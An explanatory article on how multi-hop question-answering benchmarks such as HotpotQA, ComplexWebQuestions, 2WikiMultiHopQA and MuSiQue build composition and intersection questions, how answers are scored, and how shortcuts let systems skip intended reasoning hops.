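# Multi-hop benchmarks of entity-bridge questions: how intersection and composition questions are built and what they measure

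## What is an entity-bridge question, and how is it scored?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer is meant to depend on two or more separate facts. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare question-answering systems. The best known are HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, both from 2018, 2WikiMultiHopQA from 2020 and MuSiQue from 2021. In most of their questions, an entity (a particular person, place, organisation or work) links the facts. Researchers first used these benchmarks to test networks trained for little besides question answering, and now use them mostly to test general-purpose language models.

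*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader first finds that the band's singer and songwriter is Thom Yorke, then looks up his birth date, 7 October 1968. Each step that finds one fact is called a hop. Yorke is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next and that the question leaves unnamed. This is a composition question (also called a chain or bridge question) because the answer to one hop is needed to find the next.

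*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018), which introduced ComplexWebQuestions, gives the example "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" The answer is *Water for Elephants*, the film that appears both in the list of Pattinson's films and in the list of films Stoff produced. This is an intersection question, or conjunction, because the answer must satisfy two or more conditions at once. Both people are named in the question, so the reader has no unnamed person to identify first and can start with either list.

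A comparison question compares two named entities on a shared property, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" (Jordan played for two, Bryant for one). Small changes in wording can change how many articles are needed to answer the question. Yang and colleagues point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, while asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

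*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) separates intersection and comparison questions, which allow parallel retrieval because they already contain every name worth searching for, from composition questions, which require sequential retrieval. Yang and colleagues classified 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and found 42 chains through a bridge entity, 27 comparisons and 15 intersections. Of the other 16, eight were rarer multi-hop types, six needed only one paragraph and two had no answer in the text.

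### Composition and intersection as operations on sets

The difference between the two main types is easiest to pin down with a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity. Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022), in *QAMPARI*, a benchmark of questions with many answers, treat a knowledge base K as a set of triples such as (Barack Obama, received award, Nobel Peace Prize). Applying a relation r to an entity e returns a set of entities:

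r(e) = { x : (x, r, e) ∈ K }

So "received award", applied to the Nobel Peace Prize, returns everyone who has won it. A composition applies a second relation to whatever the first one returned:

r₂(r₁(e)) = { x : for some y, (x, r₂, y) ∈ K and (y, r₁, e) ∈ K }

In the Radiohead question e is the band, r₁ is "singer and songwriter of", r₂ is "birth date of", and x is the date. Yorke is the y, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. An intersection has no y:

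r₁(e₁) ⊓ r₂(e₂) = { x : (x, r₁, e₁) ∈ K and (x, r₂, e₂) ∈ K }

Both conditions apply directly to x, and swapping them changes nothing. Swapping the relations in a composition usually produces nonsense.

The number of hops depends partly on which relations the knowledge base contains. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use the question "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" The question names one relation, but answering it from Wikidata, the knowledge base they used, takes two triples, from Lincoln to his mother Nancy Hanks Lincoln and from her to her father James Hanks. They call this an inference question. They also combine question types. To say whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the director who was born first, a reader has to find two bridge entities,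 the directors, and compare their birth dates.

### Chains, branches and mixtures

Questions with more than two hops can connect those hops in different ways. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents each question as a graph. Each node is a single-hop question, and an arrow runs from one node to another when answering the second requires the answer to the first. The simplest shape is a line. For example, finding the currency used where Billy Giles died takes three hops, from Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from Northern Ireland to the pound sterling.

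In other shapes, two branches meet. One MuSiQue question is about the year when the business that gave "McDonaldization" its name first opened in the country where Horndean lies. One branch identifies McDonald's and the other identifies England. They can be solved independently, but the last hop, finding when the first McDonald's opened in England (1974), needs both answers. MuSiQue has six shapes, with two to four hops, and most questions are chains. Its development set, on which researchers normally report scores, has 2,417 answerable questions according to *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026). In *ConRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) kept only the 2,066 straight chains for an experiment, so about one in seven questions has branches.

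Talmor and Berant's main example mixes a chain with an intersection. It concerns the city that is the birthplace of the author of *Without End* and that also hosted Euro 2012, the European football championship. They work it out as follows:

1. A search for the author returns two people, the novelist Ken Follett (whose book is really called *World Without End*) and the poet Adam Zagajewski.
2. A search for each one's birthplace returns Cardiff for Follett and Lviv for Zagajewski. The composition step keeps the union of these results.
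3. A separate search returns the host cities of Euro 2012.
4. The intersection step keeps what the two sets share.

In symbols, ({Cardiff} ∪ {Lviv}) ∩ {Warsaw, Kiev, Lviv, …} = {Lviv}. The wrong author passed the first hop, but the football condition eliminated him. This helps in finding the answer but makes the question a weaker test, because a solver can reach the right city without settling who wrote the book.

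### Three test settings

A system can be tested on the same question in three settings. In the closed-book setting, it gets no documents and has to rely on what it learned in training. In the distractor setting, it gets the supporting paragraphs, which the benchmark's makers marked as necessary, mixed with distractors that do not support the answer. HotpotQA uses two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors, which Yang and colleagues picked by word similarity to the question. In the open-domain setting, the system has to find the evidence itself in a large collection. HotpotQA's collection is the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total.

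The open-domain setting lowers scores most on chain questions, because the second search term is missing from the question. On questions built around a bridge entity, the score of Yang and colleagues' 2018 baseline system fell from 59 points in the distractor setting to 30 in the open-domain setting. On comparison questions, which give both names to search for, it fell only from 55 to 51.

The setting can also change how many hops a question needs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. A system is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives a former name, so a system can answer without using the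 reserve. If it had to search all of Wikipedia, which covers thousands of animals, it would need the reserve to identify the right one. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question needs several hops depends on both the question and the supplied evidence.

More text can also remove a hop. Thom Yorke's Wikipedia article opens with his birth date and his role in Radiohead, so one paragraph is enough to answer a question meant to require two. To prevent this, *HopWeaver* (2025), a method for generating multi-hop questions, requires that no single document connect two entities that are not neighbours in the chain. This rule is easy to enforce over ten paragraphs but close to impossible over the whole web. In the closed-book setting nobody can check it, because the "documents" are whatever the model learned in training.

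### Scoring the answer

The two standard scores come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier benchmark of single-paragraph questions. Exact match is 1 if the response is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, while answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before computing either score, the official script lowercases the text and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", according to the copy in AllenNLP's *squad* module. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

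F1 combines two fractions. Precision P is the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the response. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference for the Radiohead question is "7 October 1968" and a model responds "He was born on 7 October 1968". Three of its seven words match, so P = 3/7, and R = 3/3, which gives an F1 of 60. Here is how that compares with other responses:

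| Response | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1968 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 100 |
| October 1968 | 0 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 80 |
| 7 October 1986 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 67 |
| He was born on 7 October 1968 | 0 | 3/7 | 3/3 | 60 |

F1 can score a short wrong answer, such as the wrong year, above a correct answer written as a full sentence. This mattered less when systems copied short spans out of a paragraph, but chat models tend to answer in full sentences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's F1 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, ranged from 18.7 to 52.9 when only the answering prompt changed. People do not reach 100 either. On SQuAD, one person's answers got an F1 of 86.8 when scored against other people's, and most of the shortfall came from disagreement about inessential words.

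Recent work therefore often uses a second language model as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the response and asking whether the two answers agree. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this method on four benchmarks, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 model answers by hand. The correlation with their marks was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model, where 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of measure can change a model's score greatly. Mixtral 8x7B's answers to HotpotQA questions scored 7.1 by exact match and 89.0 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge.

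Judges also make mistakes. The weakest of the three that Ho and colleagues tried reached only 0.65, and all three did worse on answers such as job titles than on numbers. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) treats the judge as a secondary measure because its verdicts can change with the judge model and the prompt. Ho and colleagues found that prompt wording made little difference, so for short answers the choice of judge seems to matter more.

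A judge also can't correct a bad answer key. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 MuSiQue questions and discarded seven as defective. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The key gives Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza himself is an equally good answer, and all nine models tested gave it. They reviewed only questions that most models had failed, so they would have missed defects in easier ones.

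Scoring is not yet standardized. Tao and colleagues use a judge for MuSiQue, while *Compositional Self-Improvement*, from November 2026, still uses exact match against the official list of accepted answers. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore differ because of the scoring method alone.

### The intended route and the recorded answer

Yang and colleagues also tried to score part of the reasoning path. Crowd workers marked the sentences that support each HotpotQA answer, and a system has to identify these supporting facts as well as answer the question. The supporting-fact score is exact match or F1 over the set of sentences. A joint score multiplies the answer's precision by the sentences' precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. A system that answers perfectly but lists the two correct sentences along with two incorrect ones gets a joint F1 of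 67. The 2018 baseline had an answer F1 of 58 in the distractor setting and a joint F1 of 41. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues went further in 2WikiMultiHopQA by requiring systems to write out the chain of triples.

These scores reward a system for naming the right evidence, which it could do without using that evidence to reach the answer, such as by picking sentences that share words with the question. Many current tests don't ask for evidence at all. Tao and colleagues, for example, used a standard prompt for MuSiQue and HotpotQA to tell their models to output only the answer.

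Benchmark designers plan a sequence of hops for each question, but the usual score depends only on the final answer. Tao and colleagues list three ways a model can reach that answer without following the hops: it may remember the answer from training, find a shorter path through text that nobody marked as relevant, or pick up a surface cue. All three could work on the Radiohead question. A model may have seen Yorke's birth date next to the band's name thousands of times in training, or it may read the one paragraph that contains both facts. Or the supplied paragraphs may include only one musician's birth date, in which case the word "born" is enough to find the answer.

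Each of these is a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips at least one intended hop. Min and colleagues found in 2019 that shortcuts were common in HotpotQA. On intersection questions, a system can also check one condition and guess at the other. Euro 2012 had eight host cities, so a system that knows nothing about the author of *Without End* still has a one-in-eight chance of guessing Lviv, and that guess scores the same as an answer reached by working through every step.

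## How are composition questions built?

To build a composition question, a researcher takes a single-hop question and replaces an entity in it with another question whose answer is that entity. In an example from *HopWeaver*, "Who directed *Cast Away*?" becomes "Who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland?" Talmor and Berant applied this rule to knowledge-base queries to make ComplexWebQuestions, and some researchers still apply it by hand. For *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write chains of questions over about 40 million Wikipedia and US government files, which share no links or query language that a program could follow. An annotator writes a question about one document, uses the answer to ask a question about another document, and repeats. Each finished question draws on about 13 documents, and at least four people review it.

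Larger benchmarks use knowledge bases, hyperlinks or language models to automate at least the search for two facts that share an entity. It is usually possible to show that a two-hop route to the answer exists, but much harder to show that there is no shorter one.

### Paths through a knowledge base

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built two early benchmarks, WikiHop and MedHop, from facts in knowledge bases. For WikiHop they worked as follows:

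1. They took a fact from Wikidata, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India), and removed the last item to get a query: (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). If the Wikipedia article on the gardens already contained the answer, they dropped the fact.
2. They connected each article to the entities it mentions, and each entity to its own article, so that moving through the network is like clicking on Wikipedia links. They used only the first paragraph of each article.
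3. Starting from the gardens, a program followed the connections through chains of up to three articles and recorded every country it reached. The gardens' article mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The article on Mumbai mentions India, while the one on the Arabian Sea mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia.
4. If the program had reached India, the articles it visited became the context and the countries it reached became the answer options. If not, it discarded the question.

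The query contains only one relation, "country", so the solver has to work out that the city is the intermediate step. The solver can't just pick any country mentioned in the articles, because the search is designed to include articles that lead to wrong countries. The program also left out any other value that Wikidata lists as correct, so each question should have exactly one right option.

The program uses only which names appear in which articles and never checks whether the text along the chain supports the fact. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 WikiHop questions by hand and found 45 with a single answer that followed, or probably followed, from several documents. Another 26 had more than one plausible option, sometimes because the options included both a county and the country it lies in. Nine questions needed only one document, and in the remaining 20 the documents did not support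 the recorded answer.

Crowd workers, who saw only the documents on the path to the right answer, found more one-document questions. Among the questions whose answer they accepted, they judged that 44% needed just one document. Many of these documents contained a strong hint. For example, the intended way to find Witold Cichy's citizenship is to look up his birthplace in a second article, which places the town in southern Poland. But his own article already calls him a "Polish footballer", which a program searching for the word "Poland" misses.

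The search also created correlations between documents and answers. If the article on London was in the context, for example, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A simple program scored 74.6% without reading any text. It picked the option that was most often correct when one of the supplied documents was present. Welbl and colleagues counted how often each document occurred with each correct answer and discarded every question with a pair that occurred more than 20 times. The program's score fell to 36.7%, and the training set shrank from about 528,000 questions to 44,000. The final benchmark has 51,318 questions in total.

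Each MedHop question asks which drug interacts with a given drug, and the two are linked through proteins mentioned in the abstracts of medical papers. For example, one abstract connects leuprolide to a protein, and another connects that protein to triptorelin, the answer. Some drugs interact with far more drugs than others do (aspirin interacts with 743), so a program that always chose the most common answer scored 58%. MedHop has 2,508 questions, too few to correct this by filtering. When the researchers instead replaced the drug names with random placeholders, the program's score fell to 10%.

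Welbl and colleagues also tested whether BiDAF, a neural reading model, used the start of the chain. They deleted every document that mentioned none of the answer options, which removed the opening documents on the path, and re-ran the model with placeholders in place of the options. Its WikiHop accuracy fell from 54.5% to 44.6%. They took this as a sign that BiDAF combined documents. But on the subset where most annotators had agreed that the answer needed several documents, accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 57.7%.

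### Hyperlinks and crowd workers

Yang and colleagues wanted HotpotQA's questions to be in ordinary language and not limited to the relations in a knowledge base, so they had people write them. They used hyperlinks only to choose what people wrote about, because they had found in pilot studies that most arbitrary sets of paragraphs do not allow a meaningful multi-hop question.

HotpotQA uses a graph with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* whenever the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. For example, *a* can be the band Radiohead and *b* Thom Yorke, the bridge entity. Some linked pages make poor bridges. Thousands of articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and workers struggled to write questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The researchers therefore tested sample pairs by hand from each of 591 categories of popular pages and kept the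 categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question.

Collection then ran as a loop:

1. With probability 0.75, a program picks a bridge page *b* from the curated pages and a random article *a* that links to it. A worker reads both first paragraphs and writes a question about them.
2. Otherwise, the program picks two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker writes a comparison question.
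3. In both cases the worker marks the sentences that support the answer.

The hyperlink guarantees that the two paragraphs are related, and the worker who writes the question makes it readable but may not make it need both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues paid bonuses to workers who wrote the most questions, or the most per hour, which rewards speed. They then checked three to ten questions from each of the most prolific workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they labelled all of that worker's questions as easy. They labelled 18,089 questions as easy this way. The check could not identify single-paragraph questions by workers who usually followed the instructions, or by the less prolific workers, whom they did not sample.

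To sort the HotpotQA questions not already labelled easy, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on two thirds of them and tested it on the remaining third, rotating until it had attempted every question. It answered 60% correctly with high confidence, and they labelled those 56,814 questions medium. The remaining hard questions supplied 15,661 training examples, plus a development set and two test sets of 7,405 questions each. The full dataset has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues kept the easy questions out of the development and test sets but left them in the training data because they improved the network, though accounts of HotpotQA sometimes describe them as removed.

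"Hard" here means hard for one network in 2018, which is not the same as needing two hops. In hand-checked samples, 93.3% of the medium questions were multi-hop, against 92.0% of the development set, so sorting by difficulty did nothing to raise the share. It did change the mix. Intersection questions made up 32% of the medium sample but only 15% of the hard one, so the network found these easier than chains. The counts below come from two samples of 100 questions each:

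| Reasoning needed | Development and test sets | Medium and hard training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chain through a bridge entity | 42 | 38 |
| Comparison of two entities | 27 | 20 |
| Answer must have several properties | 15 | 29 |
| Property of a named entity, found through a bridge | 6 | 2 |
| More than two supporting facts | 2 | 7 |
| One paragraph is enough | 6 | 2 |
| No answer in the text | 2 | 2 |

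The fourth row contains chains whose questions give no hint of a bridge, as in WikiHop. One such question asks which city a Marine Corps unit is in. According to one paragraph, the unit is at the Cherry Point air station, and according to the other, the station is in Havelock, North Carolina.

The 6% in the second-to-last row is the researchers' estimate of the share of questions that one of the two supporting paragraphs can answer alone. It doesn't count questions that become easy because the eight distractors are poor decoys. A distractor picked by word similarity probably shares the question's vocabulary but may not contain a rival answer. When the researchers removed the distractors, their baseline's F1 rose only from 58 to 64. By contrast, when Welbl and colleagues cut WikiHop's context down to the documents on the correct path, BiDAF's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 81.2%. The models and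 metrics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that WikiHop's decoys, which lead to answers of the right type, misled models far more.

### Templates and logical rules

Ho and colleagues went back to a knowledge base for 2WikiMultiHopQA, and added checks against the text. A program fills in question templates with facts from Wikidata, and the supporting paragraphs are the summaries at the top of the matching Wikipedia articles. The benchmark has 192,606 questions of four types:

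- 86,979 compositional questions, which spell out both relations, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?"
- 57,989 comparison questions, with templates adapted from HotpotQA's.
- 40,160 bridge-comparison questions, which compare the directors or producers of two films.
- 7,478 inference questions, like the one about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather.

The inference questions come from 28 logical rules, which Ho and colleagues selected by hand from the output of a rule-finding program. One of them is:

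father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c)

If b is the father of a, and c is the father of b, then c is the paternal grandfather of a. Wikidata lists the 6th Earl of Exeter as the father of the 7th, and the 5th as the father of the 6th. From these facts, the program can generate the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?"

To build a chain, the program picks an entity *e*, follows one relation to a bridge entity *e₁*, and follows a second relation to the answer *e₂*. It keeps the chain only if the paragraph about *e* mentions *e₁* but not *e₂*, and the paragraph about *e₁* mentions *e₂*. This blocks the simplest shortcut, which is finding the answer in the first paragraph. The rule that derives a person's nationality from the country of their birthplace failed this check so often that Ho and colleagues dropped it, because most Wikipedia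 biographies open with the person's nationality.

The program also discards a chain if Wikidata lists a second possible bridge. For example, it keeps a grandchild question only if the grandparent has a single child on record, which is one reason there are so few inference questions.

Each question comes with its evidence path, which is the two triples that the program followed, or more for a bridge-comparison question. The 2020 baseline reproduced these triples with an F1 of only 15, while the best of three graduate students scored 79 on a sample of 100.

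The paths contain errors because the program checks only whether a name appears in the paragraph. For the fact that Hrant Dink was the husband of Rakel Dink, it found a sentence calling her the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which doesn't show that they were married. Ho and colleagues caught some such cases with extra rules, but in 100 randomly chosen training questions they found eight where the article did not support the Wikidata fact. In 2026, Bänziger and colleagues checked only whether they could locate each bridge entity in both documents it connects, and found 95 failures among 6,785 questions, or 1.4%. Their lower figure makes sense if most of the errors concern the relation, since a sentence can contain both names without showing how they are related.

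Ho and colleagues chose harder distractors than HotpotQA's. They retrieved 50 paragraphs by word overlap and kept those about the same type of entity as the supporting paragraphs, so a question about a person comes with paragraphs about other people. Still, a one-hop model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, solved 154,878 of the questions, about 80%. They put these into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the remainder. A one-hop model scored 55.9 F1 on the finished benchmark, against 64.6 on HotpotQA, which they cite as evidence that many of their questions need both hops. Part of the gap may come from moving the questions that such a model could solve into the training set, and with a score of 55.9, many of the remaining questions could still be solvable by shortcuts.

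### Questions written by language models

Templates can only produce questions about relations already in a knowledge base. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *QA Is the New KR*, avoided this limit by starting from 65 million single-hop questions that a language model had written about Wikipedia passages. They joined two questions whenever the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, "Who was the Roman proponent of hedonism?" (Lucretius) and "What is the name of Lucretius's book on atomism?" (*On the Nature of Things*) combine into a question about a book on atomism by a Roman proponent of hedonism. A reader who knows one famous ancient book on atomism can answer the combined question without using the clue about hedonism. After filtering, Chen, Cohen and colleagues had over six times as many bridge questions as HotpotQA, and they judged the quality similar.

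*HopWeaver*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, describes a pipeline that starts from raw text and involves no human writers. It produces comparison questions as well, but these are the steps for a chain:

1. A language model reads a random Wikipedia article and picks a bridge entity in it that is not the article's own subject. It then writes a search query for further information about that entity.
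2. A search program looks for a second document that adds something new. It scores each candidate by its similarity to the query, minus small penalties for resembling the original article or the candidates already chosen. The weights are 0.87, 0.03 and 0.10. Another model, trained on which documents had led to usable questions before, then reorders the list.
3. The language model writes two single-hop questions. The answer to one is the bridge entity, and the other contains the bridge entity and has its answer in the second document. The model merges them into one question that leaves the bridge unnamed. If this fails, it tries the next document.
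4. A different language model reviews the result and accepts, edits, rewrites or rejects it.

The pipeline discarded 37 attempts while producing 100 chain questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29 of them because the model could not write a suitable pair of single-hop questions. The reviewing model rejected only four. A thousand questions cost about $8, far less than crowd workers would cost.

Shen and his co-workers, who built the pipeline, relied mainly on five language models to judge quality. The judges decided that 96.4% of the Gemini-written chain questions needed several documents, compared with 92.8% for both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 91.2% for MuSiQue. This ranking is hard to trust because it puts MuSiQue last, although Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue specifically to prevent the shortcuts that Min and colleagues had shown in 2019 to be common in HotpotQA. The judges seem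 to have rated whether a question looks like a multi-hop question. Three master's students agreed with the judges on 94% of 50 pairs, but they only had to choose the better question in each pair, which doesn't test whether the judges can spot a shortcut.

The researchers also checked by hand 100 reasoning paths for questions written by the open model QwQ-32B and found 92 correct. This shows that the intended route usually works, but not that a solver has to take it. Finally, they gave models 100 chain questions with and without the supporting documents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 29% exactly right without the documents and 51% with them. Another 18 of its answers with the documents were correct but worded differently, so its accuracy with them was about 69%.

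The improvement shows that the documents help, so many of the answers didn't come from recall of training data. It doesn't show that GPT-4o used both documents, because the researchers never supplied only one. In one of their examples, the question describes a structure in the diaphragm and asks which medical condition its compression causes. The bridge entity is the median arcuate ligament, and the answer is median arcuate ligament syndrome. A reader given only the document about the syndrome would find a condition whose cause involves compression, and no competing answer.

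### Why a unique bridge is not enough

The question about how the founder of Versus died shows that a chain can pass every check and still be answerable in one hop. In Ho and colleagues' example, one paragraph covers the fashion line Versus and mentions Gianni Versace as its founder, and the other covers Versace and his fatal shooting by a gunman.

Suppose first that the chain goes through HotpotQA's procedure. The Versus article links to Versace, and a worker following the instructions reads both paragraphs, writes the question and marks one sentence in each paragraph. The program then searches for eight distractors using words such as "founder", "Versus" and "die". The search doesn't require any distractor to include a cause of death. If none does, a solver can ignore Versus and find the right answer by looking for a cause of death.

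2WikiMultiHopQA's program checks that Wikidata lists one founder for Versus, that the Versus paragraph mentions Versace but not his cause of death, and that Versace's paragraph does mention it. The chain passes all three checks. The distractors now include other people, because Ho and colleagues match them by type. But short biographies rarely include the cause of death, so Versace's paragraph may still be the only one that does.

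In the notation used earlier for knowledge bases, the uniqueness check requires that r₁(e), the set of founders of Versus, has exactly one member. This prevents the question from having two correct answers. Whether the second hop depends on the first is a matter of a different set, made up of every value of the second relation that the supplied paragraphs contain. If T is the set of facts in those paragraphs, this is

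A = { x : for some y, (x, r₂, y) ∈ T }

For the Versus question, A is the set of all causes of death mentioned in the context. If A has only one member, the solver can answer without identifying the founder, even if he is unique. Identifying him matters only if A has at least two members and the rest of the question's wording doesn't reveal which one is correct.

A gets a second member more easily for some relations than for others. If the question asked when the founder of Versus was born, the same distractors would probably work well, because nearly every biography opens with a birth date. Ho and colleagues combine 13 first relations with 22 second relations, which range from date of birth to place of detention. Matching distractors by type works much better for common relations than for rare ones, so two questions from the same generator can have equally valid evidence paths even though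 only one of them requires the bridge.

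## How are intersection questions built?

Researchers usually build an intersection question by taking a question with several answers and adding a condition that only some of them meet. This is easier to automate than building a chain, because any two facts about the same entity will do and there is no need to find a suitable bridge. The hard part is making the answer depend on both facts.

### From a database query to a question

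For ComplexWebQuestions, Talmor and Berant started with WebQuestionsSP, a set of 4,737 simple questions. Each comes with a query in SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge bases, that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a large knowledge base whose maintainers stopped updating it in 2016. The Robert Pattinson question went through five steps:

1. A program took the seed question "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" Its query has two triples, (Robert Pattinson, film role, *c*) and (*c*, film, *x*). The answer is *x*, and *c* is a record that Freebase keeps for each performance. A reader needs only one fact here, so the number of triples can overstate the number of hops.
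2. The program searched Freebase for a triple that is true of some of these films but not all of them. It found (*x*, produced by, Erwin Stoff) and added it to the query.
3. The longer query returned *Water for Elephants*, which became the recorded answer.
4. A template turned the new triple into words, giving "What movies have robert pattinson starred in and that was produced by Erwin Stoff?" Talmor and Berant wrote 687 such templates by hand, covering 462 Freebase relations.
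5. A crowd worker rewrote this as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?", and one or two others checked the new version.

Conjunction is one of four rules for making a query more complex:

| Rule | Change to the seed query | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Add a second condition on the answer | 45% | "What films star Taylor Lautner and have costume designs by Nina Proctor?" |
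| Composition | Replace a named entity with a description that fits only that entity | 45% | "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" |
| Superlative | Sort the answers by a number and keep the top one | 5% | "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" |
| Comparative | Keep the answers above or below a given number | 5% | "Which of the countries bordering Mexico have an army size of less than 1050?" |

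About 200 workers produced 34,689 questions at an average cost of 11 cents each. They earned a bonus for departing substantially from the machine's wording, and their versions averaged 13 words, compared with 16 for the machine's. They reordered the words in 45% of the conjunction questions but only 13% of the composition questions, whose steps have a fixed order.

### What the conjunction rule guarantees

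Let A be the set of answers to the seed question, and B the set of everything that meets the added condition. The new answer set is A ∩ B, and the rule requires that

∅ ≠ A ∩ B ⊊ A

The added condition must keep at least one seed answer and remove at least one, so the seed condition alone is never enough, at least according to Freebase. But the rule allows B, the set of entities that meet the added condition, to fall entirely within A, the set of seed answers. In that case, the added condition alone gives the whole answer and the solver can ignore the seed.

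Suppose that 20 entities meet the seed condition. These three added conditions all satisfy the rule:

| Entities that meet the added condition | Of those, also among the 20 | Chance of a right guess from the seed condition alone | Chance from the added condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 in 20 | Certain |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 20 | Certain |

Only the first question needs both conditions, and a solver who ignores the seed still gets it right a third of the time. In the last row, only one entity meets the added condition, so any other condition in the question is redundant.

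The examples that Talmor and Berant published include questions that need both conditions and questions that can be answered from one. The Pattinson question needs both, because he has made many films and Stoff has produced others, such as *Edge of Tomorrow*. In a question about which amusement park in Madrid has the Stunt Fall ride, the ride's name is enough to identify the park, because Stunt Fall is a single roller coaster. In "Which university whose mascot is The Trojan did Derek Fisher attend", the mascot is unnecessary because Fisher, a basketball player, attended only one university.

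The same test applies to HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues illustrate questions whose answer must have several properties with "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists Dave Parker among several current and former Pirates. The other is about Parker and gives his nickname. A solver can answer the question from the second paragraph alone, unless one of the eight distractors describes someone else with that nickname. A search of all of Wikipedia would find others, including the boxer Carl Froch, and then knowing the baseball team would help. But Parker's own paragraph says that he played Major League Baseball, so the solver still wouldn't need the list of Pirates.

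The Pattinson question has the same weakness as the Thom Yorke question, because a single web page about *Water for Elephants* is likely to name both its star and its producer. Yang and colleagues noted in 2018 that a single sentence of text might be enough to answer some questions built from knowledge bases.

### How early systems did

If one page or one clue is often enough, a system that never splits the question should do better on intersections than on chains. *Evaluating Semantic Parsing against a Simple Web-based Question Answering Model* (Talmor, Geva and Berant, 2017) gave some evidence of this before ComplexWebQuestions was released. It tested a system on ComplexQuestions, an earlier set of 2,100 questions. The system sent each whole question to Google, collected 100 search snippets and ranked the phrases in them by features such as frequency and nearby words. Its F1 was 32.6, against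 40.9 for the best system that used Freebase.

When they sorted a sample of questions by type, the web system did well on conjunctions and poorly on compositions and superlatives. They suggest that several snippets can support the right answer to a conjunction, some matching one condition and some the other. The evidence is weak because only about 10% of ComplexQuestions are conjunctions and 7% are compositions, so each result is based on very few questions.

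Talmor and Berant then tried splitting the questions in ComplexWebQuestions. Their model chose a point at which to cut the question, sent each part to the web system and combined the answers as in the *Without End* example. They scored precision@1, the share of questions for which the top answer exactly matches one in the key:

| System | Precision@1 |
|---|---|
| Whole question, no splitting | 20.8 |
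| Splitting when the model's confidence favours it | 27.5 |
| Splitting whenever it would in fact help | 33.7 |
| Human with Google and four minutes per question | 63.0 |

The human score is based on 100 questions. In 27% of the human failures, the answer was right but worded differently from the answer key, so a fairer score would be about 73. The gain from splitting questions shows that decomposition helps with finding evidence, but not how many questions required it, because a whole question can also fail when it is long and awkward to search.

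GPT-4o, a newer model, shows the same difference between types. In *Beyond Chains*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on ComplexWebQuestions without any documents or knowledge base, and it answered 50.6% of conjunctions and 41.3% of compositions. The order reversed when it planned the steps and looked each one up in Freebase, answering 59.1% of conjunctions and 66.2% of compositions. One likely reason is that a composition can succeed with one or two good candidates at each step, while a conjunction can fail if either of its candidate lists is incomplete.

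### Stricter rules for choosing conditions

For QAMPARI, Amouyal and colleagues require that neither condition's answer set contain the other's and that the two sets share at least five entities. Neither condition is then redundant, but one may still determine nearly the whole answer. If 200 entities meet the first condition, six meet the second and five meet both, a system that returns the six gets an F1 of 91 without checking the first condition.

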